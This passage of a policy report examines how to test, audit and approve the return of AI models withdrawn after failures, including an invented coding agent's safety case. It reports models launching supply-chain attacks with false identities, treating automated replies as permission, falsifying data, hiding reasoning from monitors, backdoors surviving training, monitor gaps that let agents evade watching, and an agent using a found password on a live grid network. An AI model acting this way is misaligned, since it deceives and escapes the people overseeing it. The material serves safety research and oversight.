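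Souly and colleagues tested whether Astra would try a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it depends on. Astra did so in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios than the other two models. Astra created false identities, misled the people who maintained the software and tried to get harmful code accepted. Help Net Security calls these completed attacks, but Souly and colleagues also counted attempts that the simulated maintainer blocked. The true rates could be higher, because some runs reached their limit while the model was still trying to set up an account.

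OpenAI and AISI each tested Astra and Sol on difficult hacking tasks with the models' cyber safeguards off. Astra looked far safer than Sol on OpenAI's honeypot, but it was more than four times as likely as Sol to attack an outsider in AISI's simulation. If OpenAI had offered Astra as the repair for Sol, its own test would have supported a claim that AISI's result undermined. This is a strong reason to have people outside the company write some of the scenarios.

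AISI then added one sentence to the instructions, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the ten scenarios where Astra had attacked most often, attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Clarifying the instructions is an easy and evidently useful repair to the system. But Astra still attacked outsiders in about 8% of runs after such a plain instruction, which means it has a fault in its weights.

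In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. It always got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated that reply as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automatic. Teaching a repaired model to ask first therefore does little good if no one is there to answer.

The test itself also affects the result. An earlier round of AISI's work, which OpenAI reported in the system card, found the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. AISI later made the simulation more realistic, which may account for part of the increase to 29%. If testers improve a test after running it on the unrepaired model, they have to run that model again on the new version. Otherwise they can't tell how much of any change in the result came from the repair.

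The testers then switch the safeguards back on, because users will interact with the whole system. Souly and colleagues expect that OpenAI's safeguards would have blocked much of what they saw. If a model attempts an attack in 29% of runs and the safeguards stop 99% of the attempts, an attack gets through in about 0.3% of runs. The developer should report the rates with and without safeguards, because readers can't tell from the lower rate alone how much it depends on the safeguards.

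### Whether light retraining brings the behaviour back

A repair may suppress a behaviour without removing it. The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared. Some wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted flaws when told it was 2024.

The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). In adversarial training, developers provoke the bad behaviour and train against it. In some cases this taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they hid the behaviour better and looked safe. The experiment showed that a model can pass safety training with a dangerous behaviour intact. The researchers had put the behaviour there themselves, so the experiment didn't show that ordinary training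 produces such behaviour.

Later studies found similar weaknesses in models that nobody had sabotaged. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that retraining a commercial model on only ten harmful examples could undo much of its training to refuse dangerous requests, and that even harmless retraining weakened those refusals somewhat. Retraining can also partly reverse unlearning, which tries to delete particular knowledge from a model. In 2024 Deeb and Roger retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed. The models then recovered other removed facts and regained 88% of their original accuracy.

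To check whether the repair removed the fault or only suppressed it, testers briefly train a copy of the repaired model on harmless, unrelated work and repeat the earlier tests. They should do the same with a similar model that never had the fault, because any retraining can loosen a model's behaviour a little. If the repaired model goes from 0 failures in 100 tests to 20, and the comparison model goes from 0 to 1, the repair mostly suppressed the fault.

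This test matters even if no attacker can reach the weights, because developers routinely retrain their models to improve them. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Until someone has shown that a repair lasts, the developer should repeat the main tests after every update, because a newer version can easily be worse. According to Rai (2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*), OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor.

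### Checking whether the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra for three days and found that the model mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, or 50.6% when set to reason for as long as possible. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo concluded that, given the high rate of evaluation awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

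The 2025 anti-scheming study found evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can change what it does. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from a model's written reasoning, and rarer when they added them. This awareness also rose after the anti-scheming training, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from the model getting better at recognizing tests. Ordinary capability training raised awareness too, so a developer can't avoid the problem just by leaving out the anti-scheming training.

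Testers can make a model less aware that it is being tested by making the test more like real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past internal coding tasks, cut each conversation off at a certain point and had each model continue from there. When another model had to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Astra still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks. In the tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

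That comparison is reassuring only if what models detect shows up in their written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating details in it. OpenAI also admitted that if the model covertly underperformed in a test, "we would likely be unable to catch it", the newsletter Transformer reported. The company has since announced a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading reasoning monitors in some tests, according to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

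To check whether the repaired model passed its tests because it detected them, researchers also need to look at its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They compare the activations in obvious tests with those in ordinary use, look for a pattern linked to detecting a test, then weaken that pattern and repeat the test. If the failures come back, the earlier good results depended on that detection. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found that suppressing such patterns increased misbehaviour in some tests.

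This method is promising but far from complete. In 2024 Anthropic researchers found that simple measurements of activations could pick out sleeper agents about to misbehave, though the behaviour had been planted and its trigger was known. In a more realistic exercise in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the one without it failed. A repaired model may have no hidden objective, so an unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence than a successful one.

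Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Souly and colleagues think Astra may have carried out some of its attacks because it believed its surroundings were simulated. Testers should still count these attacks as failures, even if a developer argues that the model would never do this for real. A model that attacks whenever it thinks nothing is real is safe only if it never mistakes reality for a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 had convinced itself that it was in a simulation when it published a malicious package on the real internet.

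### Setting terms for the red team

Red-teamers look for failures that planned scenarios miss. A report that they "found nothing serious" is meaningless unless readers know how much effort went into the search. The developer should therefore agree with them on a budget, a level of access and a stopping rule before they start, and publish all three with the results.

The red-teaming budget covers people, time, computing power and the number of attempts. If an attack works 1% of the time, an attacker has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and a 63% chance in 100. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models against attacks, measured how often hidden instructions in documents or websites could hijack a model. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, the success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Red-teamers should report results for several numbers of attempts,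 including the number a determined attacker could make.

How long testers work matters as much as how many attempts they make. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections would stop an attacker from exploiting the flaws. After more work, CAISI combined them with a way of hijacking the agent to produce an attack that succeeded about half the time. If CAISI had stopped at its first assessment, OpenAI might have concluded that the flaws were harmless.

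Red-teamers should be able to see the model's reasoning, switch off its safeguards and compare it with the unrepaired version. Apollo could read Astra's reasoning but not Sol's, so it had to compare Astra's level of awareness with the older GPT-5.5's. Some red-teamers should also work with only a customer's access, to show what an ordinary attacker could do. Red-teamers should also use some methods that are new to the model. For part of its own testing, for example, OpenAI took half of its hostile prompts from an automated attacker it had not used in training.

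AISI reported in November 2026 that the way testers select attacks can make a monitor look more reliable than it is. The developer shouldn't select the attacks alone, because it knows which ones its monitor handles well.

If the team gets the model to cause the original kind of harm even once, the exercise ends and the model goes back for repair. Otherwise, the team continues until it has used the whole budget, so that the developer can't stop as soon as the results look good. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps a test running where uncertainty is high and stops it once an estimate is precise or stable enough. This can save a lot of computing power when measuring a common failure. For a rare one, the developer should set the number of runs in advance, because a series of runs without a failure can look stable long before it rules out a dangerous rate.

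### When to go back to an earlier checkpoint

A developer can patch the failed model with more training or retrain from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved earlier in training. Patching is faster and keeps everything the model has learned, which may include whatever caused the failure.

A patch is reasonable when the failure was narrow, the repaired model does well in unseen scenarios with its safeguards off, and light retraining doesn't bring the behaviour back. The developer should return to an earlier checkpoint if light retraining does bring it back, if the model misbehaves again when researchers suppress signs that it recognises a test, or if each patch fixes one version of the problem and another appears. In that last case, more patches will probably only teach the model to pass more tests.

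To choose which checkpoint to restart from, testers can run the original test on a series of saved copies. In a hypothetical case where the failure rate was 1% in March, 2% in April, 11% in May and 30% in June, the developer should restart from the March checkpoint or an earlier one. The developer shouldn't rely on the date of the first known incident, because a later search of the records can turn up earlier signs, as OpenAI's did.

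Going back to an earlier version of the model doesn't help if the developer then repeats the same training. The new model may learn the same habits unless engineers remove the impossible tasks and rewards for cheating, both of which OpenAI found in its own training.

The safety part of the retraining may take fairly little time and data, at least for failures that people already know how to measure. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 train a version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, using some 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on an audit of ten kinds of misbehaviour to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, so the score isn't an independent result. The developer would also have to repeat any capability training that came after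 the checkpoint it restarts from, which could take much longer.

An earlier checkpoint may already contain a weaker form of the tendency, too rare for the original test to detect. Testers therefore have to restart the count of clean runs and use scenarios that neither repair used.

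## External audit, and who should sign off

After the tests, someone has to judge whether the results justify redeploying the model. The developer has to take part because it knows the model best. But it shouldn't be the only judge, because it would get most of the benefit of redeployment and bear only part of the loss from a second failure.

Even a developer with no such bias can overlook the same thing in both the repair and the test. GPT-6 Astra looked far safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's honeypot, but did worse in the simulation written by people outside the company. OpenAI accepts this reason for outside assessment. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which it published, lists protection against blind spots among the purposes.

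How much an external audit adds depends on how much the auditor's methods differ from the developer's. In the earlier invented example, 50 of the 550 repaired models that passed the developer's test were faulty, or about 9%. If an auditor with different methods catches 40 of them, ten faulty models remain among 510, or about 2%. If the auditor only reads the developer's results, and so misses whatever the developer missed, the figure stays at about 9%.

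### Advising, certifying and holding a veto

"Signing off" can mean three jobs. An adviser examines the repair and reports on it, but the developer decides what to do. A certifier states whether the repaired model meets a written standard. Someone with a veto can keep the model out of use even if the developer wants to re-deploy it.

The outside group that reviewed the Space Shuttle's return could only advise, so NASA was able to launch with three recommendations unfinished. The FAA, which had certified the 737 MAX, could veto its return. US and UK government institutes test OpenAI's models under agreements that OpenAI describes as voluntary, so the institutes act as advisers.

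Confusing evaluation with approval can make a model look safer than anyone has judged it to be. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff approved the published summary. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face two weeks later were running on Sol. METR hadn't approved the model, and doing so was never its job, but a customer who read that an independent group had evaluated Sol could easily have thought that METR had approved it.

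An auditor needs a standard to certify that a model is fit to return, and the main developers' frameworks don't contain one. If a developer published its criteria for a model's return on the day it withdrew the model, an auditor could certify against those. An evaluator that works at a company's invitation doesn't really have a veto over the return, because the company can end the invitation if they disagree. The veto should therefore belong to a public authority, or at least to a group that the developer can't dismiss.

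### What an auditor needs

Anthropic has named four requirements for an outside evaluator, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026): expertise, financial and operational independence, enough access, and freedom to publish. An evaluator auditing a repair also needs time and the right to return and check the fixes.

Auditors can find it hard to be financially independent of AI companies. METR doesn't accept payment from them for its evaluations, but according to METR's *Featured Research*, companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which they meter a model's use. Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator (one whose staff work inside the company), has closer commercial ties. It is an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture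 “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic and Accenture both expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand capacity in this area. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. These ties don't show that Faculty's findings would be biased, but they give Accenture a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

Who appoints the auditor matters as much as who pays, and at present companies choose their own evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". After investigating the Hugging Face intrusion, METR and Redwood said that worry about deterring other developers from inviting outsiders in had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They stood by their findings, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s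 call for independent reviews*. An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still depend on its goodwill. One remedy would be for developers to pay into a common fund and for a public body to assign the auditor. The developer could object to a conflict of interest but couldn't pick a friendlier firm.

The auditor has to be able to run both the repaired model and the failed one, with the safeguards on and off. It also needs the original logs, because summaries leave out whatever the summariser thought unimportant. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they had pointed out gaps. For unreleased models, METR thinks outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The auditor should also be able to interview staff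 privately, since an engineer can tell an auditor which question to ask.

Auditors need the expertise to contain a dangerous test, because recreating a break-out in a badly sealed environment could cause another one. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two of its outside testing partners had identified incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test.

The auditor's conclusion should apply only to the version the auditor examined. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are a good example. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, then the revised version of 3 March. It published both reviews with an account of the differences, and promised another review if the public version changed in a way that affected its opinions. For a repaired model, any change to the weights or the surrounding system should likewise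 reopen the audit.

### The METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI

The closest thing to a trial run of such an audit took place at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents for misbehaviour. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could use internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises.

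They wanted to know how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored, and whether an agent could disable or evade the monitoring. They estimated that about 75% to 94% of the traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model was eligible for monitoring, according to the broadcaster CNA. By that estimate, about 6% to 25% of the traffic would have gone unmonitored, however good the monitor was.

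If the monitor catches 99% of the misbehaviour in the traffic it covers, and misbehaviour is spread evenly across all traffic, it catches between 74% and 93% of the total. It would catch less if a model could tell which traffic was unmonitored and misbehaved more there.

The researchers also found several new vulnerabilities that could have let agents hide actions from the monitor, keep new agents from being watched, or gain wider permissions than intended. The published accounts don't describe any agent doing these things.

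OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, from which OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not disclose such redactions on their own authority, as they could in some earlier evaluations. They had agreed to these terms and explained that the pilot wasn't meant to give the public a full view of the monitoring system, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a report by CNBC. They expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

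### What such an audit would support

If OpenAI had wanted to return the failed research model to internal use in August and had offered this audit in support, the audit would have been a good reason to refuse. A vulnerability is real even if the researchers had little time to find it, and a developer can't rely on its monitor to contain a suspect model that might be able to hide from it.

METR and Redwood's audit would have been a poor reason to approve redeployment. They haven't verified the patches OpenAI says it has made. They tested the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. The audit also covered a safeguard, so it provided very little evidence about whether the model still had a tendency to break out.

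The pilot project was also small. Two people working 40 hours a week for three weeks would put in 240 hours. FAA staff spent over 60,000 hours on the return of the 737 MAX, more than 250 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair, because the FAA was reviewing an aircraft and the project covered one monitoring system. But a decision to return a model to service would depend on many such systems, and on the model itself.

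Two researchers can estimate how many flaws they have missed if they work separately at first. Suppose one finds eight flaws, the other finds six, and four are the same. The second researcher found half of the first one's flaws, which suggests that the second finds about half of all flaws. Six is then about half the total, so there are about 12 flaws. Together they have found ten, which leaves about two. The estimate is usually too low because both researchers tend to find the easy flaws, but a large estimate would be a clear sign that the audit should continue.

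An audit for re-deployment should also explain how each flaw affects the developer's argument, because this tells a decision-maker much more than a count of flaws. In an earlier exercise, METR (2026) had one staff member attack part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems for three weeks. He found several new vulnerabilities, and METR judged that none of them severely undermined the major claims in Anthropic's sabotage report.

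After the fixes, the two original researchers should retest every weakness on the new system, look for variations, and measure the monitor's coverage again. Someone new should join them, because the developer now knows how the original two think.

### A minimum policy for sabotage or escape

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has proposed a bare minimum response for a company that finds a model in normal use has seriously tried to escape or to sabotage research. The company should disclose this publicly and halt virtually all use of every model of similar or greater capability. It could then re-deploy one of those models, even internally, only if an independent group with expertise in AI safety and no conflict of interest agrees. If a government has appointed a suitable group, that group should decide. Before re-deploying a model, the company should publish the decision, the reasons for it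 and the names of the group's members.

Shlegeris would apply all this even if the company believed it had found the cause and fixed it in a new model. That is the right choice given how OpenAI's first fix went in July 2026. It also closes the loophole of replacing a failed model with a related one under another name.

He wants the group to decide whether deploying the model is the company's best way to reduce risk. This is a stricter test than weighing benefits against possible losses. A model that would earn $2 billion fails it unless using the model also makes a disaster less likely, perhaps because researchers need it to study the fault or to defend against other systems. He thinks deploying a model known to be working against its developer is justified only in desperate circumstances.

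It is debatable whether the policy would have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents were taking a test with their hacking filters off, which isn't normal use, and most of them ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a company could reasonably say that the trigger had not been met. But GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale and took part, and on a broader reading OpenAI would have had to halt Sol and every model at least as capable. The policy as written lets the company decide whether it applies, so the same outside group should probably also make that decision.

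Halting every comparable model would also affect customers whose own model hadn't failed, including any hospital that couldn't switch quickly. A narrow exception under close supervision would solve most of that problem. Finding people for the review panel is harder. Those who understand these failures best have often worked for an AI company or rely on one for access, and excluding all of them might leave the panel without enough expertise. Publishing the names in advance helps, because outsiders can object to a member before the model returns to use. Shlegeris guesses that companies in this position won't behave as responsibly as his policy requires.

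### The September pledges and what came of them

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. The two companies have since taken different approaches.

Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing the withheld text, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

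METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic has two lower tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity group in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length.

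| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run, with a wider study of monitoring still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about internal-only models |
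| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These are useful projects, and Apollo's is fairly substantial. Six people will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only after confirming it independently or getting a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses to give a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

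But this isn't employee-like access. No evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages, as Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries the NPR story, OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the evaluators' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

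Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also said the company was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion. The three researchers have a grievance against OpenAI, but the published terms support their claim.

As thezvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps to its own safety practices and commitments. This is the most important gap for a decision about a model's return. If OpenAI withdrew a model, set criteria for its return and then brought it back without meeting them, none of these evaluators would be responsible for noticing. Transluce might come closest to that role in a follow-up planned for early 2027, when OpenAI intends to show it how test results inform release decisions.

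Anthropic compares its own arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work full time inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people can't audit a frontier AI company. He is right about the numbers, but the difference in authority is bigger. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change, whereas METR has very good access but can only advise.

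### Leaks, and who controls publication

Companies worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. Two people told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports and redacts only confidential information.

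The worry has some basis. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys to public AI models in 2026 and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds a frontier company's secrets is an attractive target, so it should have to meet the same security standards as the company's own staff.

Practical measures can address most of the remaining risk. In the pilot, the researchers' devices stayed in the building. Evaluators can also sign confidentiality agreements that protect designs and customer data without restricting their conclusions. If a company redacts something, readers mainly need to know whether the missing part affects the conclusion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, handled this well. It stated that nothing redacted had been important to its conclusions, except where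 the text noted otherwise.

Two other ideas under discussion would do more harm. Having a company employee watch the evaluators at work may make staff less willing to speak openly to them. Barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time may make it harder for them to notice that two companies' models share a fault.

Some conflicts will remain, because information about how a model was trained can be both a trade secret and the best evidence about its failure. In those cases, the evaluator could give the full report to a government body bound to secrecy and publish its conclusion with a note that the body holds the evidence. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter to ask for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

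### Who could sign off now

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest power of any body inside the AI companies. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025, this board-level committee can halt a model's release, and presumably it could also block a model's return. But the committee belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI and owns a large stake in it, so it isn't independent of OpenAI in the way that the FAA is independent of Boeing.

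President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the one-page text doesn't cover how to carry it out. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which leaves open what would happen to a company that ignored it. ITPro reports that OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, so the accord may already have had some effect.

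California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe the role of outside evaluators but not to hire any. Two other California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors, but neither became law that year. AB 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and an early version gave developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits.

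SB 813 would have created certifiers, which no current arrangement does. Certifiers could compete for developers' business by being lenient, and the legal protection that came with certification would make a lenient certificate more valuable. A model that fails after certification should lose that protection until a different body has examined the repair.

An auditor's signature also means little unless readers know how deep the audit went. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to describe that depth. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and level 4 is continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. They recommended level 1 as the baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

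Those targets are sensible in ordinary times, but a brief audit that accepts the company's evidence without checking it is too weak for a model that has nearly caused a catastrophe, especially if the company missed or played down earlier warnings. The auditor should at least collect its own logs and choose its own tests.

Who signs off could depend on the failure. If a model broke a minor rule in a sealed test, the developer can reasonably decide alone and publish its reasons. After a near miss, an auditor whom the developer didn't choose should certify that the repaired model meets criteria published in advance. After an actual catastrophe, or serious sabotage or escape in normal use, a public authority should hold the veto. Until one has that power, a group of the kind Shlegeris describes is the best substitute. If the auditor and the developer disagree, the model should stay out of use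 until they settle it.

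## Arguing for return and bringing the model back in stages

To judge whether a model should return, an auditor needs a safety case, a written argument that the risk is low enough. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and industries from carmaking to healthcare have used them since.

In a safety case, the developer has to explain why its test results support its conclusion. When a test report records 1,000 clean runs, for example, the developer has to show that those runs resemble the work the model will do, and explain what protects people if they don't. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) notes that deployment comes in many types and degrees, so the developer has to argue that the model is safe enough for a particular use.

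### A safety case for an invented coding agent

Suppose a coding agent called Lathe fixes faults in customers' software. While working for an electricity company, Lathe couldn't get a test to pass. It found a password in an old log file, used it to log in to the company's live control network, and restarted a server. The restart left operators unable to see part of the grid for 40 minutes. Nobody lost power, but on a day of high demand the same action could have blacked out a region. The developer treated the incident as a near miss, withdrew Lathe from every customer, and now wants to bring it back.

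| Part of the case | Question to answer | The developer's answer for Lathe |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What exactly is safe enough? | Lathe can suggest software fixes without harming any live system |
| Scope | Which version, users, permissions and period? | One fixed version, working on copies of code with no network connection, for 20 trained engineers and 60 days |
| Cause | Why did the failure happen? | The logs contained passwords, nobody monitored logins, and training had rewarded passing tests by any route |
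| Repair | What has changed? | Engineers cleaned the logs, cut the network connection, added monitoring and retrained Lathe from an earlier checkpoint with corrected rewards |
| Evidence | Why believe that the repair works? | Lathe made no unauthorised logins in 600 replays of the incident, compared with 72 in 600 before the repair |
| Counter-evidence | What is the best reason for doubt? | With the safeguards off, Lathe tried to use a stolen password in 3 of 1,000 new scenarios |
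| Voiding conditions | What would make the argument invalid? | Any change to the weights, tools or permissions, a gap in monitoring, or a confirmed attempt in real use |

The developer's argument for return depends on Lathe having no network connection to live systems, so it can't reach one even if it tries to log in. The developer doesn't claim that Lathe has stopped trying to use passwords it finds, because the evidence wouldn't support that. By the rule of three, 600 clean replays put the rate of attempts in the original situation below about 0.5%. In the new scenarios, Lathe made three attempts in 1,000, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.8%. At that rate, Lathe might make one or two attempts a day if 20 engineers each gave it ten tasks daily.

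An auditor should then ask how else Lathe could do harm. The obvious route is its code. Engineers will install Lathe's fixes in customers' software, and a fix could contain a harmful change that nobody notices. Suppose the red team found nothing harmful in 1,000 of Lathe's fixes. It then planted 50 harmful changes of its own, and the human reviewers caught 46. Up to 0.3% of Lathe's fixes could still be harmful, and reviewers would miss about 8% of those.

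At 200 fixes a day, that allows for up to 0.6 harmful fixes a day, of which about one every three weeks would get past the reviewers. The true number may well be zero, but the developer can't show that it is. One harmful fix every three weeks is far too many for an electricity company, so the auditor should reject the case as it stands.

The developer could respond by having Lathe fix 10,000 old faults and checking every fix without installing any. If none is harmful, the upper limit on the rate of harmful fixes falls from 0.3% to 0.03%, and at most about one every seven months could get past reviewers. That still leaves up to a one-in-four chance that a harmful fix gets through during a 60-day trial. The developer should therefore also narrow the scope to software whose failure would only be an inconvenience, and leave power companies out.

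Someone outside the repair team should write up the counter-evidence, because people who have spent months on a repair will tend to explain its failures away. For Lathe, the three attempts are more informative than the 600 clean replays, since they show that the tendency survived retraining. The developer has to answer each such point or make a smaller claim. It could answer this one by pointing out that Lathe has no network connection, but that answer no longer holds once Lathe gets one.

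The conditions that void the approval have to be observable. An engineer can check "The monitor misses more than 1% of sessions on any day" by counting the sessions. "Lathe becomes unsafe" is useless as a condition because people will disagree about whether it has happened. The approval should also expire at the end of the 60 days, so that the developer has to ask again even if nothing has gone wrong.

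### Four stages of return

Even if the auditor accepts the revised case, Lathe shouldn't return to all its old work at once. A staged return adds one kind of exposure at a time, so the developer can collect evidence for the next step while the possible damage is still small.

| Stage | What Lathe may do | Evidence needed to move on | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Offline use | Fix old faults in copies of code, with nobody installing the results | Reviewers check 10,000 fixes and find none harmful | One harmful fix, or one attempt to leave the sandbox |
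| 2. A few trained users | Suggest fixes to 20 engineers, who install them after review | 12,000 tasks with complete monitoring, and a new test of the reviewers with planted changes | A confirmed attempt to get round a limit, or reviewers catching fewer than 90% of planted changes |
| 3. Limited permissions | Read a few live systems with its own temporary password, but change nothing | 50,000 tasks in which Lathe uses no other password, including some with one left in view | Use of any password that nobody gave it |
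| 4. Wider access | Work for more customers and make approved changes to live systems, with power companies last | A new safety case for each group of customers | Any of the earlier triggers, or an unexplained incident at a customer |

The hardest step is from the second stage to the third. Until then, the lack of a network connection protects everyone from Lathe's tendencies, but afterwards people depend partly on Lathe's restraint, which failed the first time. Another 12,000 clean tasks without a connection would give the developer very little evidence of what Lathe would do with one. Before the third stage, testers need to give it a simulated connection, leave passwords where it can find them, and see whether it uses them.

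OpenAI's progression from research to internal use to public release creates a similar problem. OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. As the model gains access, the company relies more on its alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. This order is reasonable for a new model, but if a model was withdrawn because of its tendencies, each step relies more on alignment that has already proved unreliable. The evidence about those tendencies therefore has to get stronger at each step.

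The developer should count tasks rather than weeks, because a quiet month proves very little if few people used Lathe. The tasks also have to be as long as the real ones. OpenAI has described a model that can work towards a goal through repeated attempts over a long period. Earlier models stopped when they hit the limits of a sandbox, but this one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. Ten thousand five-minute tasks might never bring out that behaviour.

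The trained users in the second stage know Lathe's history and are looking for trouble, so they will probably catch more harmful changes than ordinary customers would. Their catch rate may therefore also make Lathe's return look safer than it is. Before the fourth stage, testers should plant harmful changes in the work of some ordinary users, with their employers' consent, and use those users' catch rate in the calculation instead.

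### Triggers for withdrawing it again

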